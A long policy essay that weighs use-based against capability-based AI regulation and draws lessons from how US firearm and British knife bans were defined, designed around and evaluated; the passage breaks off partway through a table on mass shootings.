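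Texas has already put intent into an AI statute. Since January 2026, state law has prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime (Texas Legislature, 2025). If a badly tested chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, its developer doesn't appear to have broken this rule unless that was the developer's aim. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* describes another section of the law, which prohibits AI systems made "with the sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights and, read literally, would not cover a developer who also intended to make money.

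### When punishment comes too late

The threat of punishment works best on people who think they might get caught. Suppose a fraudster can make $5,000 from a scam and would pay $200,000 to avoid prison. If he thinks he has a 1% chance of going there, the expected cost is only $2,000, so the scam still looks profitable. At 3%, the expected cost is $6,000, which is more than he would make. Training prosecutors, as Perault suggests, could therefore prevent some crime as well as punish it. But it would not deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack.

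The law can act before any harm is done, as Britain does with people who possess articles for use in fraud. The Budapest Convention's explanatory report says that Article 6 is meant to stop dangerous acts "at the source", before anyone has broken into a computer. Such laws can also deter suppliers, who usually fear death and prison even if their customers don't. This approach helps less when the attacker needs no supplier. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can prepare an attack without buying anything suspicious or sending a request that a company could see.

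Some harm is also irreversible. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, observe that governments have usually adapted to new technology after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. The collision was terrible for the people on board, but others could still write better rules afterward. Mark and Scher doubt that people would have that chance after losing control of an AI system more intelligent than they are.

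Wang and colleagues largely accept this point. They would allow rules based on technical features, such as training compute, when three conditions hold: rules about use are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its drawbacks. They think general-purpose AI may meet these conditions where it could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. In such cases they see value in making an act impossible rather than merely illegal.

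This is quite close to the position of Anderljung and Hazell, who also prefer to deal with most misuse after it happens. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Perault, Casado and their colleague Jai Ramaswamy want lawmakers to wait until they better understand AI's *marginal risk*, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do without it. This is a sensible way to avoid banning a chatbot for repeating what is in a library book. But for a kind of attack that has never happened, the clearest evidence of marginal risk would be the first successful attack, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

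Governments can also reduce the danger without restricting AI models. Wang and colleagues describe a *risk chain* for biological weapons. An attacker starts with an idea, turns it into data such as a genetic sequence, makes a living organism from the data, and then has to grow, test and spread it. Suppliers can screen orders for biological materials, and governments can license researchers and require secure laboratories. These measures don't require a definition of a dangerous model. They could fail if AI helped attackers find a route that uses uncontrolled materials, and Wang and colleagues want regulators to check for this.

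### Hammers, cars and explosives

The hammer analogy is persuasive partly because a hammer is such a harmless product. Bengio (2024), a pioneer of modern AI who supported SB 1047, responded to such arguments by noting that cars, electrical appliances and houses all have to meet safety rules. Perault is right that the law punishes murderers whatever weapon they use, but that doesn't mean governments ignore how companies make things.

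Mark and Scher describe several products that need approval before anyone can sell or use them. The FAA approves an aircraft's design and separately approves its production. A new drug goes through laboratory research, human trials and a government review, and monitoring continues after it goes on sale. The owner of a nuclear reactor needs permission to build it and a licence to operate it.

Most of these rules guard against accidents and defects, though. Crash standards protect people when a driver makes a mistake, but they don't stop a driver from deliberately hitting a pedestrian. Bengio's examples therefore support requiring AI developers to make reliable products, but offer less support for requiring them to prevent deliberate misuse.

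Explosives are a better comparison for deliberate misuse. In the United States, manufacturers need a federal licence and most buyers need a permit, because a single buyer could kill many people and arresting the bomber afterwards wouldn't help the victims. Miners and demolition companies can still get explosives after some paperwork. The equivalent for AI would be vetting users before giving them access to a few dangerous capabilities. The comparison is imperfect because chatbots have many more everyday uses than dynamite, so requiring a licence for them would inconvenience far more people.

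Perault's comparison of AI models to internet protocols is better than the hammer analogy. Protocols are shared technical rules that let computers exchange data, and US law put no special obligations on the people who developed the main ones. Like AI models, protocols are general-purpose and easy to copy. But so is encryption software, which the US government restricted during the same period by listing it as a munition and requiring a licence to export it.

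### Outdated definitions and lasting copies

Lawmakers who regulate models have to specify which ones. Casado and his colleagues argue that even the definition of "AI" is unstable and that any rule about development will soon be obsolete. California's SB 1047 offers some support for their argument. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, published in June 2024, Howard urged the state to regulate AI systems, the products people use, rather than the models inside them. He then learned from the state's privacy committee that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence was originally meant to cover systems, though the bill had already applied it to models.

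Technical definitions also encourage people to design around them, and Wang and colleagues give an example from farming. European rules on genetically modified crops covered recombinant DNA techniques. Seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, methods that also changed the plants' genes but fell outside the rules. The mutated crops may be at least as risky as the ones they replaced. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues concede that this is a problem with precise rules in general, and that technical rules just tend to be precise.

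A commentary in Fortune (2026) also argues that anyone testing a model before release would have to foresee every task and every tool that somebody might connect to it, including tools that don't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation of AI in actual use, and compares this to how governments regulate driving and medicine. Yet drivers and doctors must pass tests before they get a licence, even though the examiner can't foresee every road or patient, so the comparison supports both testing before release and evaluation in use.

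Ng points out that the provider of an open-weight model can't control what other people do with it, and Wang and colleagues add that anyone can easily move such a model across borders. After release, governments therefore mostly have to concentrate on the users. But for the same reason, a restriction on the model itself could work only before release. The argument for regulating use is therefore persuasive for models that are already public, but much less so for models that haven't been released.

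### Who bears the cost

Perault says that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, while a startup can't. Howard likewise warned that liability for misuse would leave only big businesses able to make general-purpose tools. With fewer companies competing, customers would have less choice.

Lawmakers can answer much of this by exempting small developers. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Accountable AI's *SB 1047* says many critics ignored that limit. Regulating large developers as companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would have a similar effect. Accountable AI gives more weight to the worry that big companies would stop releasing open-weight models. Small firms that can't afford to train such a model would then be unable to build on one.

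Use-based laws can burden small businesses too, and many more businesses use AI than train large models. The Texas law applies to ordinary local companies that use AI or provide it to their customers. A dentist with an AI booking system may have even less legal help than an AI startup.

A law's burden on innocent companies depends on what it requires of them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* contrasts the Texas law with Colorado's, which focused on the use of AI in consequential decisions and imposed a duty of care and required notices and impact assessments. Texas dropped many of these obligations and tied violations to intentional acts, so a dentist with no bad intentions has little to do to comply. The drawback is that Texas may not learn about a system built or used carelessly until it has hurt someone, whereas an impact assessment might have caught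 the problem.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, may bar some restrictions on AI. American courts normally apply *strict scrutiny* to *content-based* rules, which depend on what someone says. The government must then show a compelling reason for the rule and restrict no more speech than necessary. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, Barthold (2026) argues that most current proposals would fail.

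This objection doesn't clearly favour use-based rules over capability restrictions. Barthold's examples include bans on AI companions for children and on expert advice from AI, which both target uses. Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025) that many limits on the use of AI regulate content and are therefore probably unconstitutional, with exceptions for categories such as threats and obscenity. A compute threshold doesn't depend on the content of a model's output, so it may be easier to defend in court. Laws against fraud are also fairly safe because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud.

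Lawyers disagree about how much First Amendment protection AI deserves. Sunstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, notes that although AI isn't human, restricting it may still raise serious problems if the restrictions affect human speakers or listeners. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs belong in categories that receive less protection than ordinary speech, which would leave governments more room to regulate them.

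Mark and Scher examine whether the First Amendment protects AI models themselves. In the 1990s, a researcher named Bernstein challenged encryption licensing rules that kept him from publishing his own encryption program. A federal trial court agreed that software could be speech. The appeals court didn't extend this to object code, the version of a program that gives instructions to a machine, and the case never produced a binding precedent. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its *weights*, or parameters.

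They also expect courts to allow a requirement that developers get approval before releasing a model, provided that Congress creates it and companies can challenge the decisions. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Compulsory secrecy for cryptography research, which the NSA was reportedly considering, might face the same test. The publisher of a later version of their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, notes that the subject is outside its usual expertise and that the analysis is only a starting point.

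Even modest rules are being contested in court. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013, a California law requiring AI developers to disclose information about their training data. According to LawAI, a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law, but said that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI has appealed.

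## How firearm and knife features were defined, and how makers designed around the definitions

In 1994 the US Congress banned new "semiautomatic assault weapons", a term that doesn't correspond to any one kind of gun. A semi-automatic gun fires one bullet each time the shooter pulls the trigger, then loads the next bullet by itself. Most modern pistols and many hunting rifles work this way, so Congress needed a definition that covered some semi-automatic guns but not others.

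### The 1994 ban

The text reproduced by the gun violence prevention group Giffords defines some of the firearms by name, including the Colt AR-15, the Uzi, the TEC-9 pistol and Kalashnikov rifles from three companies. It also covers "copies or duplicates of the firearms in any caliber".

For guns that weren't on the list, Congress wrote a test based on features. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* gives the version for rifles. A semi-automatic rifle was an assault weapon if it could take a detachable magazine and had at least two of these five features:

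- a folding or telescoping stock (the stock is the part that rests against the shoulder)
- a pistol grip that sticks out below the rifle
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel that could take one
- a grenade launcher

Pistols and shotguns had their own lists of features. For example, a pistol's unloaded weight counted as one feature towards the total of two if it was at least 50 ounces, and a shotgun's fixed magazine counted as one if it held more than five rounds.

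A separate rule banned new magazines, the containers that feed ammunition into a gun, if they held more than ten rounds. These are usually called *large-capacity magazines*. The rule covered magazines for any gun, so it affected many ordinary pistols that had none of the listed features.

Congress also exempted roughly 650 types or models of gun by name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Assault Weapons Ban*. One was the Ruger Mini-14, a semi-automatic rifle with a traditional wooden stock that fires the same cartridge as most AR-15s and takes detachable magazines. Supporters of the ban could say that the list reassured hunters, while opponents could ask what made the Mini-14 any safer than the banned rifles.

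People who already owned a banned gun or magazine could keep or sell it. A 30-round magazine made in August 1994 therefore stayed legal, while an identical one made in October was illegal for most people. To help tell them apart, the law required makers to mark new magazines as for export or government use, as the federal firearms agency explains in *Portions of Regulations in Part 478 that are no longer effective* (2004). Millions of the older magazines were in circulation, so buyers could usually find one, though often at a higher price.

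The ban was set to expire after ten years, and Congress didn't renew it. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' *Changes in Federal Law as of September 13, 2004* announced that federal law no longer prohibited making, selling or owning these weapons and magazines. State bans stayed in force.

### What the listed features do

None of the five rifle features makes a semi-automatic rifle fire faster, because it fires as fast as the shooter can pull the trigger. A detachable magazine does speed up reloading, since the shooter can swap an empty magazine for a full one in a few seconds. The magazine's size determines how often the shooter has to reload.

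The two sides disagree mostly about the other parts.

| Feature | Why supporters of bans list it | Why opponents object |
|---|---|---|
| Pistol grip | Helps the shooter control the rifle during rapid fire, or fire it from the hip | Makes any rifle more comfortable to hold, including a hunter's |
| Folding or telescoping stock | Makes the rifle easier to hide and to use in a small space | Lets people of different sizes use the same rifle |
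| Flash suppressor | Makes the shooter harder to find in the dark | Mainly stops the flash from dazzling the shooter |
| Bayonet mount | Belongs on a soldier's weapon | Criminals hardly ever use bayonets |
| Grenade launcher | Has no ordinary civilian use | Federal law already controls explosive grenades strictly |

The grip and the stock can make a rifle somewhat easier to control or to hide, so opponents seem to exaggerate when they call all of these features cosmetic, as they often do. The description seems fair for the bayonet mount. The 1994 test counted every feature equally, so a maker could get as much credit for removing the bayonet mount, which almost no customer would miss, as for removing the pistol grip.

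The lists also leave out some properties that lawyers now cite to defend assault weapon bans. At the US Supreme Court in December 2026, Elizabeth Prelogar defended bans in Connecticut and Cook County, Illinois. She argued that AR-15s have greater range and "wounding capacity" than semi-automatic handguns, according to *Supreme Court asks* (Bragg, 2026). Range and wounding capacity depend mainly on the cartridge and barrel length. An AR-15 without a pistol grip or flash suppressor fires the same bullet at about the same speed.

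Lawmakers could define a banned rifle by the energy of its bullet instead, but a limit low enough to cover a typical AR-15 would also cover the many deer rifles that fire more powerful cartridges. The feature list is therefore a proxy for the combination of a fairly powerful cartridge, light recoil, quick reloading and a design that armies use. It lets lawmakers ban the AR-15 without banning deer rifles, but a maker can change most of the listed features without changing how the rifle shoots.

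### One rifle under three definitions

The 1994 law banned new AR-15-type rifles with a detachable magazine, a pistol grip, a telescoping stock, a flash suppressor and a bayonet mount, because the last four were among the law's five listed features.

A maker could fit a fixed-length stock, leave the end of the barrel plain and remove the bayonet mount. That left only the pistol grip, one feature too few for the ban to apply. The rifle still fired the same cartridge at the same rate and still accepted any 30-round magazine made before the ban. Colt sold such a rifle as the Match Target, and Bushmaster sold its XM-15. The phrase "copies or duplicates" might have covered these rifles because they closely resembled the AR-15, which Congress had named, but federal officials let makers sell them if they passed the feature test.

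California lawmakers responded with a stricter test, which took effect in 2000. A semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine now counted as an assault weapon if it had even one listed feature. The pistol grip was on the list, so rifles like the Match Target were covered. The list omitted the bayonet mount, which suggests that legislators had noticed how little it mattered.

The new test still depended on the word "detachable". State regulations said that a magazine was detachable if the shooter could remove it without taking the gun's action apart or using a tool, and they counted a bullet as a tool. This rule seems sensible for older rifles with built-in magazines. In about 2007, a Californian inventor began selling the *bullet button*, which replaced the ordinary magazine release with a small recessed one that the shooter could press with the tip of a bullet but not with a finger.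 Since this required a tool, the magazine legally counted as fixed. The rifle could again have a pistol grip, telescoping stock and flash suppressor, provided the magazine held no more than ten rounds.

With practice, a shooter could change magazines almost as fast as before. Some people also sold small magnetic tools that stayed attached to the button and worked like a normal release. Fitting one made the rifle an illegal assault weapon, but the owner could do it at home in seconds. A police officer would find out only by looking at the gun.

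In 2016 the legislature changed the definition again, effective 2017. A magazine is now fixed only if nobody can remove it without disassembling the gun's action, the mechanism that loads and fires each round. Owners of bullet-button rifles could keep them if they registered them with the state. The table shows the rifle's legal status under each definition, assuming the state had not also banned it by name.

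| Version of the rifle | Federal law, 1994–2004 | California, 2000–2016 | California since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detachable magazine and four listed features | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Detachable magazine and a pistol grip only | Legal | Banned | Banned |
| Bullet button, pistol grip and telescoping stock | Not yet invented | Legal | Banned unless registered |
| Detachable magazine and no listed features | Legal | Legal | Legal |

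The 2016 amendment closed the bullet-button gap, but makers soon found others. Some sold "featureless" rifles, which keep a normal detachable magazine but have a fin behind the grip that stops the shooter's thumb from wrapping around the grip. Others sold magazine locks that open when the owner pulls a pin and tilts the rifle slightly apart, which the sellers say counts as disassembling the action. Both designs are less convenient for the shooter, since a fin grip is awkward and tilting a rifle open takes longer than pressing a button with a bullet. Each version of California's law left legal rifles somewhat less convenient than before, so the design-arounds didn't make the rules completely useless.

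### Renaming a banned model

Makers could get around definitions that relied on names even more easily. California's first assault weapons law, from 1989, listed makes and models and had no general feature test. It named the TEC-9, a cheap pistol with a magazine in front of the trigger. The manufacturer moved the carrying-strap attachment and sold nearly the same gun under the name TEC-DC9, with "DC" reportedly standing for "designed for California".

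In 1993 a man killed eight people at and around a San Francisco law office, and two of his guns were TEC-DC9s. The next year Congress put the TEC-9 and TEC-DC9 on the federal list of banned assault weapons. The manufacturer then sold a version called the AB-10, for "after ban", without the threaded barrel and with a ten-round magazine. It could still take the larger magazines people already owned.

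A list of names is easy to apply, because a shopkeeper can check it in a minute without knowing anything about flash suppressors. Its weakness is that the maker chooses the name. Lawmakers try to deal with this by banning copies as well, but then somebody has to decide how similar a copy must be. In 2001 the California Supreme Court held that, because owners deserved clear warning, a gun in the AR-15 or AK series was not banned as a member of the series until the state had named its make and model. Small companies could therefore sell AR-15 parts under new brand names until officials added those names to the list.

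### Moving a gun into another category

American law treats pistols, rifles and shotguns differently, and a small change can move a gun from one group to another. Since 1934, federal law has required people to register any rifle with a barrel shorter than 16 inches, because such a gun is powerful but easy to hide. Pistols have no minimum barrel length. The law distinguishes a rifle from a pistol by whether its maker designed it to be fired from the shoulder.

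An AR-15 with a short barrel and no stock is legally a pistol, though it is hard to aim with one hand. In 2012 an inventor developed a brace that straps to the forearm to help a disabled veteran shoot such a pistol. The federal firearms agency agreed that the brace was not a stock. Many people without a disability then bought one and rested it against their shoulder. This gave them something very like a short-barrelled rifle, without the registration or the $200 tax that applied at the time.

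The agency first responded in 2015 by saying that anyone who fired a braced pistol from the shoulder had redesigned it as a rifle. This was close to a use-based rule, because the same gun would be a pistol or an unregistered rifle depending on how its owner held it. It was nearly impossible to enforce, and the agency largely withdrew it in 2017. In 2023 the agency adopted a rule based on the gun's design, its marketing and how people generally used it, which would have reclassified most braced pistols. A federal judge in Texas struck down that rule in 2024.

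Connecticut had a similar problem with its state ban, which defined rifles, pistols and shotguns separately. Makers sold AR-type guns that met none of these definitions. A typical one had a brace in place of a stock and a second grip at the front, and was more than 26 inches long overall. Shops called them "others". The legislature added "others" to its definition of an assault weapon in 2023, after people had been buying them openly for years.

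### Bump stocks and the definition of a machine gun

People can design around definitions based on how a weapon works, as well as lists of features. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", which seems much more closely related to the danger than a bayonet mount is. Civilians may not own machine guns made after May 1986, so a device that imitates one without meeting the definition is valuable.

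A *bump stock* is a sliding stock that lets the rest of a semi-automatic rifle move back and forth. The shooter rests a finger on a ledge in front of the trigger and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. The recoil from each shot pushes the rifle back, which moves the trigger away from the finger and lets the trigger reset. The forward push then brings the trigger back against the finger, so the rifle fires several times a second while the finger stays still.

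An early bump stock, the Akins Accelerator, had a spring that pushed the rifle forward after each shot. In 2006 the federal firearms agency classified it as a machine gun. Later makers left out the spring and relied on the shooter's hand, and the agency told them in a series of letters that their products were legal.

In October 2017 a gunman using rifles with bump stocks fired more than a thousand rounds into a concert crowd in Las Vegas. He killed 58 people that night, and two more later died of their injuries. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives then reversed its position that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns, and ordered owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Michael Cargill, who owns a gun shop in Texas, handed in two and sued.

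The Supreme Court ruled six to three in Cargill's favour in *Garland v. Cargill* in June 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that "function of the trigger" refers to what the trigger does, not what the shooter does. With a bump stock, the trigger still has to reset and release the hammer for every shot, so each shot is a separate function. He also wrote that the rifle does not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward by the right amount.

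Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the majority had paid too much attention to the gun's internal mechanism. In her view, a shooter who pulls the trigger once and then keeps up steady pressure starts a continuous burst, as with a machine gun. She also warned that the majority's reading would help makers evade the law. Justice Samuel Alito voted with the majority but agreed that a bump stock could make a rifle as deadly as a machine gun, and said Congress could change the law.

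The majority reads the text more naturally, but the dissent is probably right about what Congress feared in 1934. Congress defined machine guns by their function, but described that function through the trigger because machine guns of that time worked that way. It could have set a maximum rate of fire, which would cover bump stocks directly. But a skilled shooter can fire an unmodified semi-automatic very fast for a few seconds, so a limit on rate would need a standard test, perhaps with a standard way of pulling the trigger.

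The decision concerned only what the existing statute means. It didn't create a constitutional right to own bump stocks, and states can still ban them by name or by function.

### Pistols that convert to automatic fire

California lawmakers have also tried to regulate what somebody could turn a gun into. A *Glock switch* is a part about the size of a coin that replaces the plate at the back of a Glock pistol and makes the pistol fire automatically. Switches have long been illegal for almost everyone, because the federal definition of a machine gun includes parts designed to convert a gun into one. But they are cheap, and people can order them from abroad or make them on a 3D printer.

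A law signed in October 2025, AB 1127, therefore targets the pistol. It prohibits California dealers from selling "machinegun-convertible" pistols starting in July 2026. The definition covers any semi-automatic pistol that has a cross-shaped part called a *cruciform trigger bar* and can be converted into a machine gun, by hand or with common household tools, by replacing the back plate with a switch. This describes the design used by Glock and the companies that copied it, though the definition doesn't name Glock.

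Ease of conversion is much more closely tied to the danger than a bayonet mount is. It also concerns the maker's choices, since Glock could make its pistols harder to convert, which its customers can't easily do. The trigger bar is a narrower proxy, because a pistol with a differently shaped bar would fall outside the definition even if someone invented an equally simple switch for it.

Within weeks Glock announced that it would stop making many of its models and replace them with a "V" series. The company described this as simplifying its range. Gun dealers and journalists reported that it had changed the internal parts so that common switches no longer fitted. Some owners soon said online that they had converted the new models too, although the extra work might deter a teenager with a switch from the internet.

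Glock changed its design in response to a definition, but this was not clearly a design-around in the usual sense. If the V series is harder to convert, Glock removed some of the danger along with the feature, as legislators presumably hoped. California may not deserve all the credit, because Chicago had sued Glock over the same design in 2024 and other governments had followed, so the company had reasons to change its pistols everywhere.

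A rule like California's for open-weight AI models would ask how much work it takes to remove their safeguards.

### Zombie knives

Britain's ban on "zombie knives" at first defined them partly by their decoration. These are long, showy blades named after the horror films that inspired them. An order that took effect in England and Wales in August 2016 banned any knife with a cutting edge, a serrated edge, and words or images suggesting that it was for violence. Ministers had in mind products such as a blade with "zombie killer" written on it in fake blood.

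The words and pictures on a knife give some evidence of how the maker expects buyers to think about it, though they don't affect how well it cuts. The definition therefore resembled an intent-based rule about design. It had the advantage of leaving farmers' and gardeners' tools alone, since few of them carry threatening words. But makers could easily leave the words and pictures off, and sellers switched to blades without them, which were legal to sell to adults and just as dangerous.

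The government replaced this approach with a list of physical features in September 2024. The new order covers "zombie-style" knives and machetes with a blade longer than eight inches, a plain cutting edge and a sharp point. The blade must also have at least one of these features:

- a serrated cutting edge, apart from a short section near the handle
- more than one hole in the blade
- spikes
- more than two sharp points, with exceptions for blunt angles and for a point near the handle

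A large chef's knife has the length, the plain edge and the point, but it normally has none of the extra features, so it stays legal even though it can kill someone as easily as a banned knife. Blade length affects how deep a knife can cut, whereas the holes mostly identify a style of knife that appeals to some young men who want to frighten people.

This time the government banned possession as well as sale. Owners could hand in their knives at police stations and claim compensation during the four weeks before the ban began. Police complained that some online shops were selling off their remaining stock cheaply, which put more of the knives into private hands just before they became illegal.

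After the ban, shops could still sell a similar knife with a shorter blade, or a long one with a smooth edge and no holes, and some advertised their products as "UK legal". The definition also did not cover ninja swords, which are long and straight but usually have no serrations or spikes. The government banned those separately in August 2025, using another definition based on blade length and tip shape.

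The 2024 definition still seems better than the 2016 one. A seller can remove a slogan at no cost and without changing the weapon, but shortening a 15-inch blade to under eight inches makes it less frightening and probably somewhat less dangerous. Removing the serrations instead achieves much less.

### Sales before a ban

Instead of changing a product, makers and shops can sell a lot of it before the law takes effect. American bans usually let people keep the guns they already have, so anyone who buys a rifle in time can legally keep it for life. Manufacturers raised production sharply in 1994 for this reason.

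Assault weapon bans in Rhode Island and Virginia both took effect on 1 July 2026. *Statewide Injunction on Virginia Assault Weapons Ban Remains* (Kiser, 2026) reports that Virginia's law prohibits future sales of certain semi-automatic guns and of magazines holding more than 15 rounds, but lets owners keep what they have. Rhode Island had passed its law a year earlier. *Rhode Island, Virginia 'Assault Weapon' Bans Take Effect Today* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the co-owner of a Rhode Island shop where customers queued for an hour before opening time to collect their guns. The shop could not legally hand them over after 11:59 p.m. on 30 June.

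The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade body, counted 123,699 background checks for gun purchases in Virginia that June, 241% more than a year before. Rhode Island had 7,815, an increase of 201%. Checks rose only 11.7% nationally (Edwards, 2026, *Virginia, Rhode Island Gun Sales Soared More Than 200 Percent*), so the bans are very likely the main cause of the increases in both states.

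Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights website, adds that Virginians bought about as many guns in June as in a typical year. That conflicts with his own figure of more than 32,000 checks for July 2025 alone. At that rate, the June total would be closer to four months' worth.

He also thinks the state quite likely has at least 150,000 more "assault firearms" than it would have had if nobody had proposed a ban. That estimate is uncertain because background checks don't record whether a gun has the banned features, and more than 51,000 of the June checks were for handguns, many of which the law doesn't cover. But checks for rifles and shotguns rose to more than 43,000, compared with about 11,500 the previous July, so the number of extra rifles is probably large even if his figure is too high.

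Some of these people might have bought the same rifle a year or two later. A ban that lasts for decades could therefore still reduce the total number of rifles, while one that a court soon strikes down may increase it. The kind of advance notice that Lord Davies wanted is fair to owners, but it makes the surge worse because shops can keep selling in the meantime, as they could for a year in Rhode Island. Lawmakers could avoid much of the surge by starting a ban at once or by including guns that people already own. The second option is much harder to pass and enforce, and Edwards reports that some Rhode Island Democrats threatened to try it while the queues were growing.

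### The laws in court

Virginia's ban has barely taken effect. A state judge blocked it in late June, and WHYN's *State Judge Blocks Virginia Assault Weapons Law* (2026) reported that the order would last until 31 December or a final decision. Cortright's *Judge Blocks Virginia's Assault Weapons Ban* (2026) reported that some county prosecutors had already said they wouldn't enforce the law.

A second judge, Jeffrey Campbell, also issued an order, but people disagreed about whether it covered the whole state. On 1 July Edwards tried to order AR-15s from several manufacturers' websites as an experiment, and they refused to ship to Virginia, apparently because they didn't want to guess what the order meant. On 21 July Campbell extended it to the entire state, and shops started selling the guns again, as Kiser (2026) describes in *Virginia Gun Shops Resume Assault-Style Weapon and Magazine Sales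 After Statewide Injunction*. The order can last until 60 days after the Supreme Court rules on the Connecticut and Cook County bans, so Virginians will probably be able to buy the rifles until then unless another court intervenes.

Rhode Island's ban was still in place at the beginning of December. Ahlquist (2026), in *Rhode Island gun safety advocates and elected officials rally*, reports that campaigners gathered at the State House on 1 December to defend it, and that one group still wanted a more comprehensive law. Donnis (2026) notes in *Rhode Island's gun laws could be at risk* that the Supreme Court case also threatens the ban.

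The justices agreed on 30 June to hear the two cases and heard arguments on 2 December, but have not yet ruled. Bragg expects a decision by summer 2027. CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) describes a closely divided court. Four justices have previously shown sympathy for the challengers or wanted to hear a similar case. If all four vote to strike down the bans, the challengers will need one more vote, from either Chief Justice John Roberts or Justice Amy Coney Barrett.

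Peter Patterson, who represents the challengers, argued that the Constitution protects AR-15s because Americans commonly own them for lawful purposes such as self-defence. The court used similar reasoning in 2008 to protect handguns in the home. Several justices asked whether popularity alone was enough. If it is, design-arounds and early sales weaken a ban and also help to show that the rifles are in common use. This applies to every compliant AR-15 that Colt and Bushmaster sold after 1994 and every rifle that Virginians rushed to buy in 2026. The Virginia purchases add little to that evidence, since the industry estimates that Americans own around 30 million rifles of this type.

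A narrow ruling for the challengers might protect only AR-15s and similar rifles. Kris Brown, who runs the gun control group Brady, told Bragg that a broader ruling could also endanger limits on magazine size. Those limits are harder to design around than a list of grips and stocks, because a 30-round magazine violates a ten-round limit whatever its design.

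## Whether firearm feature bans reduced deaths

More than 45,000 Americans die from gun injuries every year, just over half of them by suicide (RAND, *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows*, 2023). People who shoot themselves usually fire once, so a limit on grips or magazines can do little to prevent suicide. Supporters of feature bans mostly hope to prevent murders, especially mass shootings.

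A ban could reduce total gun homicides, the number of mass shootings, or the number of deaths in each one, and reducing one of these may not reduce the others. Public mass shootings account for less than 1% of the roughly 20,000 gun homicides a year, according to *Public Mass Shootings* (Lundberg, Fox and colleagues, 2024), so a law could prevent all of them and leave the total almost unchanged. The evidence also differs between the 1994 federal law's ban on assault weapons and its ban on large-capacity magazines.

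### Gun crime after the 1994 law

When Congress passed the ban, it also ordered a study of the effects, which some of the same researchers updated in 2004, shortly before the law expired. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) found that criminals had rarely used the banned guns even before the ban. Assault weapons accounted for about 2% of gun crimes before 1994 in most studies, and no more than 8% in any. They made up 1% of the guns that police recovered in St Louis and 6% of those recovered in murder investigations in Milwaukee. Most were pistols such as the TEC-9, not rifles. Rifles are hard to hide, and the banned models cost more than the handguns criminals usually carry.

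After the ban, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72% in the six cities studied. The share is more informative than the count because gun crime of every kind was falling in the 1990s. Assault pistols accounted for nearly all of the decline. The use of assault rifles didn't clearly fall, but crimes with them were so rare that a change would have been hard to detect. Manufacturers were also selling near-copies that no longer met the legal definition.

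The magazine ban had less success. Before 1994, between 14% and 26% of the guns used in crime had a large-capacity magazine, and many of these guns were ordinary pistols. In the four cities with data on magazines, criminal use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s. This offset the fall in the use of assault weapons. Koper and colleagues blame the exemption for older magazines. Americans already had about 25 million of them, and importers legally brought in another 4.7 million between 1995 and 2000.

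The researchers expected little effect on gun homicides as a whole, and simple arithmetic shows why. In 2000, just over 10,000 Americans were murdered with guns. If assault weapons accounted for 2% of those murders, that would be about 200. If a ban prevented half of those 200 murders and the would-be killers didn't use another weapon, gun murders would fall by 1%, which is less than they change in most years for unrelated reasons. If the would-be killers used a different pistol instead, the total would hardly fall. The report concluded that a renewed ban's effects would be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement".

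Limiting magazine size could have reduced gunshot injuries somewhat more. In a study of handgun attacks in one city, the attacker fired more than ten shots in 3% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for almost 5% of the gunshot victims. Even a perfectly enforced ten-round limit would have spared fewer than 5% of victims, because attackers could still have fired the first ten rounds. The limit would also have taken years to work, as old magazines wore out or disappeared, and Congress let it lapse after ten years.

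The study also found "no discernible reduction" in the lethality of gun violence, according to the Washington Times (2004), which quoted the study before its release.

Opponents of feature bans often make the same point with newer figures. *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026), from NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites FBI data for a recent five-year period in which killers used knives more than three times as often as rifles of any kind. The FBI figures probably undercount rifle killings, because police reports often don't give the type of gun. But handguns account for most gun murders in which the type is known, and a ban aimed mainly at rifles can do little to prevent those.

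### The federal ban and mass shootings

The banned products appear far more often in mass shootings. Koper and colleagues cite a count of 15 attacks between 1984 and 1993 in which the attacker killed at least six people or wounded at least 12. In six of them, or 40%, the attacker had an assault weapon or another semi-automatic gun with a large magazine. A ban that barely affects ordinary murder could therefore still affect mass shootings.

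Lundberg and colleagues studied public shootings in which at least four people other than the attacker died within 24 hours. Their cases come from the Violence Project, a database that goes back to 1966. The table shows their counts and the yearly averages calculated from them. The last column gives the slope of the line they fitted to each period, after adjusting for the national homicide rate.

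| Period | Shootings | Average per year | Yearly change in the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban, 1966–1994 | 55 | 1.9 | +0.10 |
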